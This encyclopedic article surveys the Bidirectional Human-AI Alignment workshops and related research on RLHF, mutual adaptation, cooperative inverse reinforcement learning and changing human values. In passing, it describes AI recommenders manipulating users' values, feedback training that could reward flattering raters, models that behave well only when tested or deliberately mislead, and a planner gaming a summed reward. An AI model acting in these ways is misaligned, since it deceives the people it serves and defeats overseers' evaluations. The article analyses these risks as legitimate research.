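# The Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment Workshops, Between Human-Computer Interaction and Machine Learning

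## Alignment and mutual adaptation research before 2024

Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment, or BiAlign, is a series of academic meetings on how people and AI systems adjust to each other. It began in 2025 with a workshop at the machine learning conference ICLR and a discussion session at CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction. *Human-AI Interaction Alignment* (2025), the proposal for a later meeting, credits the researcher Hua Shen with starting both. The organisers hold that alignment is a two-way process in which developers fit AI systems to human values and people learn to understand, criticise and adapt to those systems.

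### Human feedback, HCI and the conferences

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems do what people intend or value, without harmful side effects. The definition leaves open what a system should follow. The philosopher Iason Gabriel listed instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, ideal preferences, interests and values as candidates. These can conflict, since people sometimes give instructions that harm their own interests.

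In machine learning the standard method is training on human feedback. Suppose a language model gives two answers to the question of how to get red wine out of a carpet. Answer A recommends cold water and answer B recommends bleach, and a paid rater picks A. Developers collect many thousands of such choices and use them to train a second program, the reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score $r$. A common formula, the Bradley–Terry model, ties the scores to the choices:

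$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula predicts that raters will pick A 73% of the time. If they pick it more often than that, training widens the gap between the scores. The developers then update the language model by reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error procedure that makes high-scoring answers more likely, so the model recommends cold water more often. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a survey, describes an early form of this method from 2017. In it, people compared pairs of short stretches of behaviour, and the reward learned from their choices was enough to train programs to play Atari games and move simulated robots.

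The rater has no further role after making the choice. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) argues from this that if alignment is something developers do to a model, evaluators will naturally test the model apart from the people who use it.

Human-computer interaction (HCI) researchers study and design how people use computers, often through experiments with users. In one of the field's classic ideas, Donald Norman described two gulfs that a user has to cross. The user must work out what to tell the system to reach a goal (the gulf of execution) and what the system has done (the gulf of evaluation).

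Both fields publish much of their work at annual conferences, where reviewers select full papers roughly as journal referees do. The leading conference in HCI is CHI, the Conference on Human Factors in Computing Systems. Its counterparts in machine learning are ICLR (International Conference on Learning Representations), ICML (International Conference on Machine Learning) and NeurIPS (Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems). A workshop is a smaller meeting inside such a conference, usually a day long. Its organisers propose a theme, invite speakers and collect papers, many of them short or unfinished. The turnaround is fast. For example, the *Call for Papers* (2025) of the ICLR 2025 Workshop on Human-AI Coevolution set a deadline of 10 February for a meeting on 27 April. Acceptance at a workshop is therefore weaker evidence of a paper's quality than acceptance as a full conference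 paper.

### Machine purposes and human values, 1960 to 1996

Researchers in both human-computer interaction and machine learning trace the alignment problem to the mathematician Norbert Wiener. In 1960 he warned that before people build a machine "with whose operation we cannot interfere effectively", they should make sure its goal matches "the purpose which we really desire". *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) quotes the warning and adds a textbook example, in which a robot vacuum cleaner rewarded for each act of cleaning up dirt does best by repeatedly dumping the dirt and cleaning it up again. Wiener's condition about interference matters as much as his point about purpose, because a person who can see what the vacuum cleaner is doing and stop it has a smaller problem than one who cannot.

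In the same year, the psychologist J.C.R. Licklider imagined a closer partnership. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (Tong, 2026) contrasts his "man-computer symbiosis", in which the computer resembles a colleague, with Douglas Engelbart's 1962 plan for augmenting human intellect, in which it remains a tool. Engelbart counted the user's methods and training as parts of the system, to be developed along with the machine, so HCI has a long history of helping the human side of the pair. The dispute over metaphors continues, with the prominent HCI researcher Ben Shneiderman rejecting talk of AI "teammates" because it blurs responsibility. He wants powerful tools that combine high automation with high human control.

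In her 1996 article "Value-Sensitive Design", Batya Friedman named the concern with values and set out a programme for addressing it. She argued that designers should account for human values while they build a system, and her main examples were users' autonomy and freedom from bias. Designers do most of the adjusting in this tradition. Researchers ask whom a system affects, including people who never use it, and which technical choices support or damage what those people care about.

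### A robot that leads or follows

Mutual adaptation, in which a person and a machine each change behaviour in response to the other, took mathematical form in robotics. Nikolaidis, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2016), in *Formalizing Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation via a Bounded Memory Based Model*, modelled a person and a robot carrying a table out of a room. They can turn the table so that the robot faces the door (plan 1) or so that it faces back into the room (plan 2). Plan 1 is better because the robot's sensors then cover the exit, but the person does not know this and may prefer plan 2. A robot that always insists on plan 1 risks losing the person's trust. A robot that simply learns the person's preference ends up carrying out the worse plan. The model steers between the two:

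1. The robot starts on plan 1. It holds equal probabilities for five possible values of its partner's *adaptability*, α: 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.
2. At each step both choose a direction of rotation. If they disagree, the table does not move.
3. The model assumes that people react to the last three steps only. A person who sees the robot following a different plan switches to it with probability α and keeps to their own with probability 1 − α.
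4. The robot observes the person's move and revises its probabilities for α.
5. It then picks the action with the highest expected reward over the rest of the task. With a partner who will probably come round it keeps to plan 1, and with one who will not it gives way.

Step 4 can be calculated by hand if we ignore the model's small allowance for random moves. After one refusal to switch, the probabilities of the five values of α, from lowest to highest, change from 20% each to 40, 30, 20, 10 and 0%. The average estimate of adaptability falls from 0.5 to 0.25, then to about 0.17 after a second refusal.

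Nikolaidis and colleagues tested the model online, with participants who clicked buttons to turn a table in a video. They made plan 2 look closer at the start and excluded anyone who still preferred plan 1, which left 69 people in three groups. With the adapting robot, 57% of participants moved to plan 1, compared with 26% with a robot that had learned its partner's preference by swapping roles in training (p = 0.036). With a robot that never adapted, everyone moved to plan 1 because there was no other way to finish, but participants rated that robot less trustworthy than the adapting one (p = 0.048), and one called it "stubborn". Satisfaction did not differ significantly between those two groups.

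The three-step memory mattered. In a pilot with 30 people, the robot looked back only one step, and in 23% of cases the human and robot kept switching plans at the same time instead of settling on one. This happened because the robot mistook a person's return to their old plan for a willingness to adapt.

These are modest results, from a short on-screen task with p-values not far below the usual threshold of 0.05. *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) gives them some support. In its experiments on joint carrying, passing each other in a corridor-like space and shared control of a robot, teams performed better with mutual adaptation than with one-way robot adaptation, and trust was comparable. The approach also has a conceptual limit, because the designers decide in advance that plan 1 is better and the robot adjusts only how hard it pushes for that plan.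 If the designers had been wrong about the door, the robot would have led the participants who were more willing to adapt to the worse plan.

Kumar, Chen and Wang (2024), in *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation*, list 77 reports on people and machines learning from each other, going back at least to 2002, many with a few dozen participants or fewer. They also found that authors use "co-learning" and "co-adaptation" interchangeably, and that "co-" sometimes means "collaborative" and sometimes "mutual".

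### Alignment during use, and across a society

Users of older software pick each operation, such as deleting a word, while users of language models describe a result and leave the operations to the system. Terry, Kulkarni and colleagues (2023), in *Interactive AI Alignment*, reworked Norman's gulfs to fit this change, using the request "Write me a TODO app" as a running example. *Specification alignment* means agreeing on what to build. The request names no programming language, platform or features, so a coding assistant might state its reading of the request and let the user correct it. *Process alignment* concerns how the system does the work, such as which code libraries it uses or whether the user writes some parts in order to learn. *Evaluation alignment* means helping the user check and understand the result, perhaps by running the program in a protected environment or adding comments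 to the code.

Users do some of the adjusting. If someone asks for code in a language missing from the model's training data, a warning corrects their idea of what the system can do. The image generator Midjourney has a command that returns four possible text prompts for an uploaded picture, and users learn from these how to phrase their own. In a later revision, Terry and colleagues call this bidirectional alignment and credit the term to Shen's 2024 review.

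Their paper offers a way to sort designs and reports no experiment of its own. It draws on a study by Liu and colleagues, in which participants found that an editable plain-language version of generated code helped them understand and debug it. The paper considers only one user and one cycle of request and answer, and it sets aside safety and deception. *SPEAR* (2026), a position paper (one that argues for a view about a field), builds on the same three parts to define alignment for AI agents that act on a user's behalf.

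In *Human-AI Coevolution*, Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues (2023) instead looked at whole populations over many rounds of interaction. They define coevolution as a process in which people and algorithms continuously influence each other. Their main example is the recommender system, which suggests videos, products or routes. Users' choices become training data, the trained system shapes their next choices, and those choices train the next version.

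Such a loop can go wrong without anyone changing their aims. Pedreschi and colleagues describe a simulation by Ensign and colleagues in which police patrol the districts with the highest predicted crime each day. Officers discover more crime where they patrol, their reports are used in the next prediction, and the resulting map of crime drifts away from the historical record. To counter the drift, a correction lowers a district's chance of further patrols as crimes discovered there enter the data. Mutual influence is therefore not by itself a sign of success, and anyone who promotes it needs an outside standard for judging its results.

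There was little evidence from real platforms. Most datasets recorded what users chose but not what the system had recommended beforehand, and outsiders did not know how often companies retrained their systems. Pedreschi and colleagues asked for data from every round on the recommendations, the users' reactions and the retraining.

### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning and the charge of one-way alignment

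*Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2024), the review that defined the framework behind BiAlign, states that alignment research in machine learning and philosophy often treats alignment as "a static, unidirectional process". An early version of the review cites Wikipedia's article on AI alignment to support this claim. In *Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, the 2025 abstract for the CHI session, Shen, Knearem and colleagues changed "often" to "primarily".

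In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, a program watches a person act and infers the reward function, a numerical measure of what the person wants. The method assumes that the person simply does the task efficiently. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues pointed out that this is a poor way to teach. Someone showing a robot how to make coffee, for example, should explain the steps and point out where the spare supplies are. They recast the problem as a game in which the person and the robot receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter θ that only the person knows. The robot revises its estimate of θ as it watches. The game does not reward teaching directly, but the person still has a reason to teach because a better-informed robot increases the reward for both.

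Their office-supplies example illustrates this with numbers. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The person first makes two items in any mix, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If θ is 0.49, the person slightly prefers staples, and someone working alone would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1. But the robot would infer a clear preference from two staples and make 90 more, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person therefore loses 0.02 on their own items by making one of each, but gains 4.1 on the robot's.

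Starting with two staples yields 92(1 − θ) over both rounds, and starting with one of each yields 51. One of each is therefore the better start when θ is between 41/92 (about 0.45) and 51/92 (about 0.55), above which two paperclips are better. A person who ignored the robot would choose one of each only when θ is exactly 0.5.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also ran simulations with 500 randomly drawn reward functions, with a program always playing the human. The robot estimated the reward better from demonstrations designed to teach than from efficient ones. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues later solved larger versions of the problem without assuming a perfectly rational person, and found the same pattern of teaching and interpretation (*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2018).

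Each player's best move in the game depends on how the other teaches or learns, so "unidirectional" does not describe this work. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues even suggest that their solutions might help train people to be better teachers, which comes close to what BiAlign calls aligning humans to AI. "Static" is accurate, because the formal definition describes θ as "static reward parameters". The person's values stay fixed however long the game lasts, and the person has nothing to find out about them. Human feedback training in the form described above fits both words and is far more widely used than the game, so the criticism holds for common practice, though not for everything machine learning had produced. In 2024 Stuart Russell and Anca Dragan, two of the four researchers who proposed the game, also questioned the fixed θ when they co-wrote a paper on alignment with changing reward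 functions, which the review cites.

The review by Shen and colleagues cites other earlier work unevenly. It quotes Wiener, takes a definition of alignment from a 2023 paper by Terry and colleagues, and cites work by Kerstin Dautenhahn and Chrystopher Nehaniv from 2000 for the idea that technology and human thinking change each other. Michael Terry and Meredith Ringel Morris co-wrote both the 2023 paper and the review. Friedman, Nikolaidis, Pedreschi and Hadfield-Menell are missing from the reference list, so their work resembles BiAlign but, on this evidence, is not an acknowledged source. The review's systematic search began with papers from 2019, which explains some of the gaps. Hadfield-Menell's absence is still odd, because the review quotes a sentence on value alignment from a 2014 white paper by Russell, and the same sentence opens the abstract of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' *Cooperative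 Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

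## The 2024 review that defined two directions of alignment

Shen and colleagues released the review in June 2024. Its 24 authors came mainly from HCI, machine learning and natural language processing (NLP), and worked at universities, Google, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Researchers in these fields used "alignment" in different senses, and the authors wanted to give them a shared vocabulary.

### From 34,213 publications to 411

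The team began with 34,213 publications from January 2019 to January 2024, mostly from the main conferences of the three fields. A keyword search of titles and abstracts cut these to 2,136. The team then kept only the 411 papers that could help answer one of six questions, such as how to put human values into a form that can guide AI development. Shen labelled every paper, and twelve colleagues each labelled a share.

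Once the framework was ready, two authors reread each paper and recorded which parts of the framework it covered. They agreed 78% of the time, but this figure isn't corrected for chance agreement. If two people each marked a rare topic as present in a random 10% of papers, they would agree on 82% of papers, mostly because both had left the topic unmarked. The broad pattern of the results is therefore more reliable than the finer counts.

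The choice of papers matters more. The conference list includes ICLR and NeurIPS but not ICML. The team also set out to exclude physical robots, games, speech and self-driving cars, though a few papers on games were included. Robotics had the most precise work on mutual adaptation, including the table-carrying experiments of 2016. Shen and colleagues concluded that current research largely overlooks long-term change between people and AI, but they had left out much of the literature most likely to cover it, so their conclusion holds best for language models.

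### Two directions and four questions

The framework has two halves. *Aligning AI to humans* means training, steering and customising AI according to what people specify. *Aligning humans to AI* covers how people adapt their thinking and behaviour to AI, and how to support them in "understanding, critiquing, collaborating with, and adapting to AI advancements". "Humans" includes people who never use a system but are affected by it.

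Each half contains two research questions. The first two below belong to aligning AI to humans, the last two to aligning humans to AI.

1. *Which values do researchers try to build into AI, and how do people express them?* Jin and colleagues, for example, tested how well language models predict people's judgements about when to make an exception to a moral rule.
2. *How can developers build those values in?* Jury learning, a method by Gordon and colleagues that the review cites, is one answer.
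3. *How do people learn to perceive, explain and criticise AI?* Shen and Huang found that explanations which AI researchers considered effective did not help people detect a system's errors.
4. *How do people and societies change their behaviour?* Li and colleagues found that AI writing assistance changed how people saw their writing, how they went about it and how well they did it.

Jury learning is designed for tasks on which people disagree. To train a filter for toxic comments, developers usually ask several people to label each comment and keep the majority's answer. Gordon's system instead predicts how each labeller would answer. The person running the filter decides who sits on the jury, for instance twelve people with a fixed share of parents. The system draws many such juries at random and takes the median verdict. Shen, Gordon and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Alignment*, a tutorial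 at NeurIPS, reported that juries chosen by participants changed 14% of a standard filter's decisions. Changes were most likely on divisive topics such as racism.

### A list of 69 values

Shen and colleagues make human values the goal of alignment, meaning that AI should do what people morally ought to do, "as defined by individuals or society". They sort these values using the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, which divides basic human values into four groups: openness to change (such as freedom and curiosity), self-enhancement (ambition and wealth), conservation (security and tradition), and self-transcendence (honesty and equality).

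Schwartz did not have AI in mind, so the review adds a fifth group, values that people want from AI tools. This group contains usability and "human-likeness", which includes transparency and autonomy. Transparency is an odd fit for human-likeness, since people are not especially transparent. The review itself suggests that checking an AI system's honesty may require looking inside it, a stricter test than anyone applies to a person.

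The full list has 69 values, and the authors name no paper for 29 of them, including loyalty, national security and protecting the environment. Some of these gaps come from how studies were labelled. Health is one of the 29, for example, although the authors cite a study on mental health elsewhere. Other gaps may not need filling, since the list also includes "social power" and the authors accept that some values, such as seeking power, may be undesirable in an AI system.

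### Gaps and future challenges

Most studies of aligning AI to humans collected explicit feedback, such as ratings, and few inferred values from indirect signs, such as the suggestions a user discards. Researchers evaluated systems automatically much more often than with people. Many studies of aligning humans to AI explained particular AI decisions, but few taught AI literacy, the general skill of using and questioning AI. Most work on collaboration assumed an assistant less capable than its user. AI's effects on social relationships and society remained largely unexplored.

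The two research communities also collected different kinds of data from people. Machine learning and NLP researchers mostly gathered numbers and text to use as training data. HCI researchers also worked with sketches and location information, and they analysed what they collected to understand people. As a result, much of what HCI had learned about finding out what people want was not being used to train models, which is the best practical case in the review for bringing the two fields together.

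The authors end with three challenges, running from the near term to the long term:

- **The specification game.** Developers have to state what people want precisely enough that a system cannot satisfy the wording and miss the point. The authors suggest combining many people's values with methods from social choice theory, the study of how individual preferences become group decisions. Designers would build interfaces that help people express values they find hard to put into words.
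- **Dynamic co-evolution.** Developers would keep updating AI as people and societies change. People would need tools for checking AI output, including output on tasks they could not do themselves.
- **Safeguarding co-adaptation.** Developers would build systems that people can halt and correct. People would practise oversight in simulations and use dashboards that flag unusual behaviour.

In *Position*, published in the NeurIPS position paper track, Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2025) used the review to argue that researchers should define "alignment" explicitly. The abstract keeps the 400-odd papers and the three challenges, but it changes aligning humans "to" AI to aligning humans "with" AI and adds "societal" to cognitive and behavioural adaptation. The preposition is the more noticeable change, because the 2024 abstract already mentioned society. In the tutorial that December, Shen and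 colleagues used "with" for both directions and divided the four questions into 11 narrower ones and 27 topics.

### Does aligning humans to AI mean conforming?

No published critique seems to address this framework by name. The objections here are inferences from its text, based partly on criticisms of other uses of "alignment".

Because aligning AI to people means holding it to human standards, "aligning humans to AI" could be read as holding people to AI's standards. Shen and colleagues guard against this reading by including criticism of AI in their definition. They also include the auditing of AI systems in this direction, and they want people to be able to recognise risky AI behaviour and stop it.

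The review's wording makes sense for beliefs but works less well for attitudes. If a medical chatbot gets one drug dose in five wrong, a nurse who trusts it completely should adjust her trust to match. But the review's category for society's reactions to AI also includes efforts to "re-calibrate societal acceptance, and manage potential backlash". A nurse who objects to the chatbot may be right, and if so, the hospital should change its plans rather than manage her objection.

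Using "with" instead of "to" removes the suggestion that people must conform. It also makes the framework's two directions harder to distinguish, because in ordinary English "AI aligned with humans" and "humans aligned with AI" describe the same relation.

*Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment in Education for Trustworthy Learning Environments* (2025) argues that people in schools should have the skill and power to challenge AI systems and improve them. *Alignment Games* (2026) proposes a way for users and AI to repair misunderstandings, but warns against making individual users responsible for safety or fairness. The same warning applies to training people as overseers, since a developer could release a poor system and rely on them to catch its mistakes. Shen and colleagues partly address this by also giving developers work under each of their three challenges.

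### How much the second direction covers

In the review, aligning humans to AI covers AI literacy, explanations, tutoring, job losses and regulation. Some of these would fit better under aligning AI to humans. Regulation counts as human adaptation, for example, but a law that forces a company to change its model adapts AI to people. Terry and colleagues' 2023 paper also counts as human adaptation, even though it supplied the review's definition of AI alignment. Shen and Huang's study of explanations appears under behaviour, though one might expect it under understanding.

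Later papers use the term even more broadly. In *Augmenting Image Annotation* (2025), bidirectional alignment describes a division of labour in which a person draws boxes around objects in a picture and a model writes the labels. In *Rationalize* (2026), it refers to how people and AI share and revise their reasoning. It is hard to think of one measurement that would show whether both projects had succeeded.

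The term "alignment" was already used loosely. According to *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), "value alignment" has no agreed meaning. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) describes conflicts between some of the aims grouped under "alignment". For example, a researcher who thinks AI causes harm through incompetence will want to make it more capable, which a researcher who fears an AI takeover may oppose. Eric Gilbert argued in a 2024 paper, which the review cites, that the sensible kind of alignment is just human-centred computing. If he is right, HCI researchers already had a name for much of this work. Gilbert later sat on the panel at Shen's tutorial.

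The review's breadth is reasonable for a literature review, because a shared vocabulary helps an HCI researcher find relevant machine learning papers and the four questions keep different kinds of work apart. But researchers also need to be able to tell when a research goal has not been met. They can do this for overreliance by counting how often users accept a wrong answer. AI tutoring offers no similar test of alignment, because a student who fails to learn programming from an AI tutor is not misaligned with AI in any useful sense. The second direction would be easier to test if it covered only people's understanding of AI and their control over it.

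### Which values should judge a changed person?

Shen and colleagues criticise others for treating human values as fixed. But if AI changes what people want, someone has to decide whether to judge the result by what people wanted before or by what they want now. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines this problem.

They extend the Markov decision process, a standard model in which a program takes an action, the situation changes and the program receives a reward. In their version the person giving the reward can change too. They write θ for that person's state of mind, including beliefs and emotions as well as preferences. The model specifies the probability

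$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

of the next situation $s_{t+1}$ and the next state of mind $\theta_{t+1}$, given the present ones and the program's action $a_t$. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, by contrast, θ never moves.

In a hypothetical example, a news app can show a user a balanced feed or an outrage feed. By her starting values, the balanced feed scores 10 and the outrage feed scores 4. The balanced feed would leave her values unchanged, while the outrage feed would change them until she scored it 12. The outrage feed therefore scores higher, 12 to 10, if each feed is scored by the values she would hold after using it.

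One could instead add up her scores as she experiences them. Suppose the change takes a day. Over $n$ days the balanced feed earns $10n$ and the outrage feed earns $4 + 12(n-1) = 12n - 8$. They tie at 40 after four days, and after five the outrage feed leads 52 to 50. An app that plans three days ahead would therefore not change her, but one that plans a month ahead would. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for cases with two possible states of mind and an irreversible change between them. If the long-run average score after the change is higher than any available without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will always cause the change.

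They compare eight standards for judging such cases and find a weakness in each. The table applies six of these standards to the invented example, on the assumption that the app shows the balanced feed if the system does nothing.

| Whose judgement counts | Feed chosen | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The starting self | Balanced | Can lock people into views they would have outgrown |
| The final self | Outrage | Rewards any manipulation that works |
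| The self at each moment | Balanced over three days, outrage over five | Can make influence worthwhile over long periods |
| The self she would have become without the system | Balanced | Rules out help in improving her values |
| A self the designers declare correct | Depends on the designers | Needs a moral judgement from them |
| Every possible self, each of whom must do at least as well as without the system | Balanced | Often permits only doing nothing |

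The balanced feed is the choice in most rows, which is probably the right answer here. But suppose the first feed plays songs she already knows and the second plays unfamiliar jazz, which she comes to love. The numbers are the same, but now many people would welcome the change. Carroll and colleagues use their own examples to show that the mathematics alone may not be enough to tell which influence is legitimate. Later judgements are sometimes better than earlier ones. *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025) describes a finding by Shankar and colleagues that users' standards shift as they see more of a model's output, perhaps simply because they have learned what to look for.

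The problem applies to systems already in use. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning roughly follow the preferences a person has at each moment. Standard human feedback training for language models resembles following the person's final preferences, because raters judge an answer after reading it. This could reward a model for flattering them. The paper uses small invented cases in which everyone's preferences are known, so it proves that each standard can fail but doesn't measure how often that happens.

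Shen and colleagues leave the choice open, since their phrase "as defined by individuals or society" does not specify whether the individual before or after the change does the defining. They also suggest forecasting how human values will develop and preparing AI to adapt in advance. In the example, an app could predict that the user will come to like outrage and get it ready for her. Their best reply came in the 2025 tutorial, where they described people as "subjects" open to manipulation, presented Carroll's model and asked which preferences AI should optimise, but did not answer the question.

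Other papers have proposed limits. *Co-Alignment* (2025) favours mutual adaptation and caps it mathematically, but leaves the proper limits of AI's influence on human thinking to wider debate. Its tests used simulated people. *Position* (2026), a workshop paper on pluralistic alignment (alignment that accounts for people's different and conflicting values), proposes a fixed minimum of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. That minimum would rule out a feed of invented stories but allow an outrage feed of true, lawful ones.

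### Outputs and hidden goals

Shen and colleagues limited the review to what models produce and left out their internal representations, the patterns of activity inside a model as it works. Two models could give identical answers in every test even if one behaved well only because it was being tested, and a researcher who looked only at outputs could not tell them apart. This limit weakens the second direction in particular, because people can criticise only what they can detect.

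The review acknowledges this problem. It warns that AI may reach a correct decision for the wrong reasons or deliberately mislead people, and it calls for research on interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. Among other ideas, it suggests comparing a model's internal signals with its behaviour, much as a polygraph compares a person's pulse with their answers. The analogy is discouraging because polygraphs are poor at detecting lies.

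Careful tests of a model's behaviour can reveal some of what underlies it. The tutorial by Shen and colleagues covers a study in which Shen, Clark and Mitra compared the values that language models state with the actions they choose, using more than 14,000 cases. It also covers a benchmark in which Ashkinaze and colleagues first pair a deep value with a superficial feature, then separate the two to see which one a model has learned to follow. Neither test would detect a model that kept up the same pretence in every case.

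## The 2025 meetings at ICLR and CHI and the workshops around them

Shen and her co-organisers took the framework to both fields in the last week of April 2025, when ICLR met in Singapore and CHI in Yokohama. They held the ICLR workshop on Monday 28 April at 9 a.m. local time. (ICLR's online schedule lists it on Sunday evening because it uses Pacific time.) CHI had opened two days earlier and ran until 1 May, so anyone at a CHI session that Monday missed the workshop, even though the series was meant to bring the two groups together.

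### The workshop in Singapore and the session in Yokohama

Fifteen people organised the ICLR workshop. Some, such as Shen, Tiffany Knearem and Tanu Mitra, work mainly in HCI. Others come from machine learning (Furong Huang), natural language processing (Antoine Bosselut, Joyce Chai) or computer security (Dawn Song), and a few, including Diyi Yang and Sherry Wu, study both language models and their users. Ten also organised the CHI session. The other five mostly study machine learning, language or security, so the organisers seem to have started with a team close to HCI and added specialists an ICLR audience would know.

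They told that audience that the workshop would focus on machine learning techniques, including reinforcement learning and interactive learning, that let AI systems "evolve in response to real-world changes". Other topics were how to specify values, how to keep people involved in training, how to evaluate alignment as it changes and what alignment means for diverse populations. Most of this concerns changing the AI, and the description barely mentions the second half of the framework, which is helping people to understand and criticise AI.

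The speakers came from a wider range of fields. Been Kim, who studies the interpretability of machine learning models, gave the first keynote. Frauke Kreuter, a statistician, gave the second. Her expertise in survey methods is relevant because training on human feedback is in effect a large opinion survey. Hung-yi Lee works on speech and language models, Dan Bohus on machines that interact with people in physical spaces, and Richard Ngo on the risks of advanced AI. Brad Myers, who directs the Human-Computer Interaction Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, also gave a keynote. ICLR's *Paper Award Announcement* (2025) lists Shen, Li, Chai and Bosselut as presenters of the workshop's paper awards.

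The CHI meeting was a special interest group (SIG) session, a short discussion less formal than a workshop. Shen and colleagues wanted to map the new research area with attendees, draft a list of goals and challenges, and set up a shared platform for researchers from HCI, AI and the social sciences.

According to *Human-AI Interaction Alignment*, the ICLR workshop received more than 100 submissions, over 100 people filled the room at the SIG, and more than 250 had joined the community's Slack channel. The organisers called this interest "overwhelming", but they were writing a proposal for their next workshop and had a reason to stress demand. The word is too strong for the ICLR total, which was roughly average by the conference's own forecast. ICLR accepted 40 of 122 workshop proposals that year and expected 3,685 submissions across the 40, or about 92 each.

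The full room at CHI is better evidence of interest, since people had to choose the session over others. But none of the figures separates HCI researchers from machine learning researchers, and a Slack channel can have 250 members even if few of them ever post. The number of submissions coauthored by people from both fields would better show whether the series was connecting them.

### Simulated voters and a restaurant booking

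Two papers that apparently appeared at the ICLR workshop illustrate the research it attracted. Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment*, asked whether a language model playing a certain kind of person makes the same moral choices as such people do. They used existing human data from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which millions of people decided whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash.

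Kim and colleagues generated 10,000 such dilemmas and put them to GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. They first gave the models no persona, then used 14 kinds of persona in opposing pairs, such as "You are a conservative person" and "You are a progressive person". For each of nine factors, including age and social status, they measured how strongly the factor swayed the choice, on a scale from −1 to 1. If respondents spare the younger group 75% of the time and the older group 25%, the score for favouring the young is 0.5. The distance between two sets of scores, $a$ and $b$, is

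$$d = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{9} (a_i - b_i)^2}$$

Two personas that differed by 0.3 on age and 0.4 on social status, and agreed on everything else, would be 0.5 apart.

GPT-4o's conservative and progressive personas were 0.48 apart, though conservative and progressive human participants answered much alike. The conservative persona favoured people of higher social status, while the progressive persona favoured people of lower status. Every demographic group in the human data leaned the same way on all nine factors.

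Personas did not reliably bring the models closer to the people they were meant to represent. Without a persona, GPT-4o was 0.85 from the average of all participants. With personas, its distance from the matching human group was smaller than that in only 6 of 14 cases, and its progressive persona was 1.16 from real progressives. GPT-3.5 started further away, at 1.02, and personas brought it closer in 13 of 14 cases.

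Kim and colleagues suggest that the political result could be a form of sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear. Stereotyping seems a better word, because no user had expressed a political opinion and the model exaggerated a difference that the human participants barely showed. A company that customised an assistant to its users' politics could likewise attribute to them views they do not hold. The newest model in the study dates from May 2024, so the numbers may not apply to current systems.

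Mai, Kaczér and colleagues (2025), in *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values*, looked ahead to AI whose work is too complex for people to judge. One existing idea is to have weaker AI systems help supervise stronger ones. Mai and colleagues object that people drop out of this process after the first round, so later changes in their values have no effect. They cite the 2024 review for the point that values change, and propose a different procedure:

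1. People regularly retrain a human-level AI on tasks they can judge, which keeps it up to date with their values.
2. A more capable model, the planner, splits a hard task into subtasks.
3. The human-level AI solves each subtask and scores the solution.
4. The planner assembles the solutions, and a rule-based checker tests whether the whole is correct.
5. The planner learns by reinforcement learning. Its reward is the checker's score plus the sum of the subtask scores.

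The plan depends on good parts adding up to a good whole, which Mai and colleagues call *part-to-complete generalization*. Their example is an AI agent that books a restaurant for a group. It has three subtasks: ask a person which restaurants they like, find one that suits everyone, and book a table. A good planner does them in that order, while a bad one books a table at every restaurant anyone mentions before looking for one that suits everyone. If four diners each name three restaurants, the bad planner makes up to 12 bookings instead of one.

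Both versions contain the same three subtasks, so their subtask scores are the same. The checker might also miss the difference if it tests only whether the group has a table that everyone likes. Mai and colleagues suggest limiting how the planner may combine subtasks, making the subtasks harder so that less of the reasoning happens during assembly, and asking the human-level AI to judge a summary of the complete solution. The summary addresses the problem most directly, but it would have to mention the 11 unnecessary bookings.

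Another weakness is that the reward adds up the subtask scores, so the planner could increase it by splitting a task into needless pieces. Three subtasks scoring 0.9 each give a reward of 2.7, while ten scoring 0.8 each give 8. Averaging the scores would remove this incentive. Mai and colleagues trained no model, and they acknowledge that the central assumption still needs to be tested. They also assume that a well-aligned human-level AI already exists. Because step 1 follows whatever people value at the time, the planner would adopt values that AI had changed, which is the problem Carroll and colleagues analysed.

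Both papers belong to the first half of the framework, which is about fitting AI to people. Neither involves people learning to use, question or resist an AI system.

### Neighbouring workshops

BiAlign had several competitors for the same researchers.

| Workshop | Main question | Typical approach |
|---|---|---|
| BiAlign (ICLR 2025) | How can people and AI adapt to each other? | Training methods, interaction and evaluation |
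| Human-AI Coevolution (ICLR 2025) | What feedback loops arise when people use AI for a long time? | Studies of repeated use and of effects on institutions |
| Representational Alignment (ICLR 2024 and 2025) | When do people and machines represent the world in similar ways? | Comparing activity inside models with human brains and behaviour |
| Models of Human Feedback (ICML 2024 and 2025) | What do people's ratings and choices really reveal? | Mathematical models of feedback and new training methods |
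| Pluralistic Alignment (NeurIPS 2024) | How should AI handle conflicting values? | Collecting and combining different people's views |

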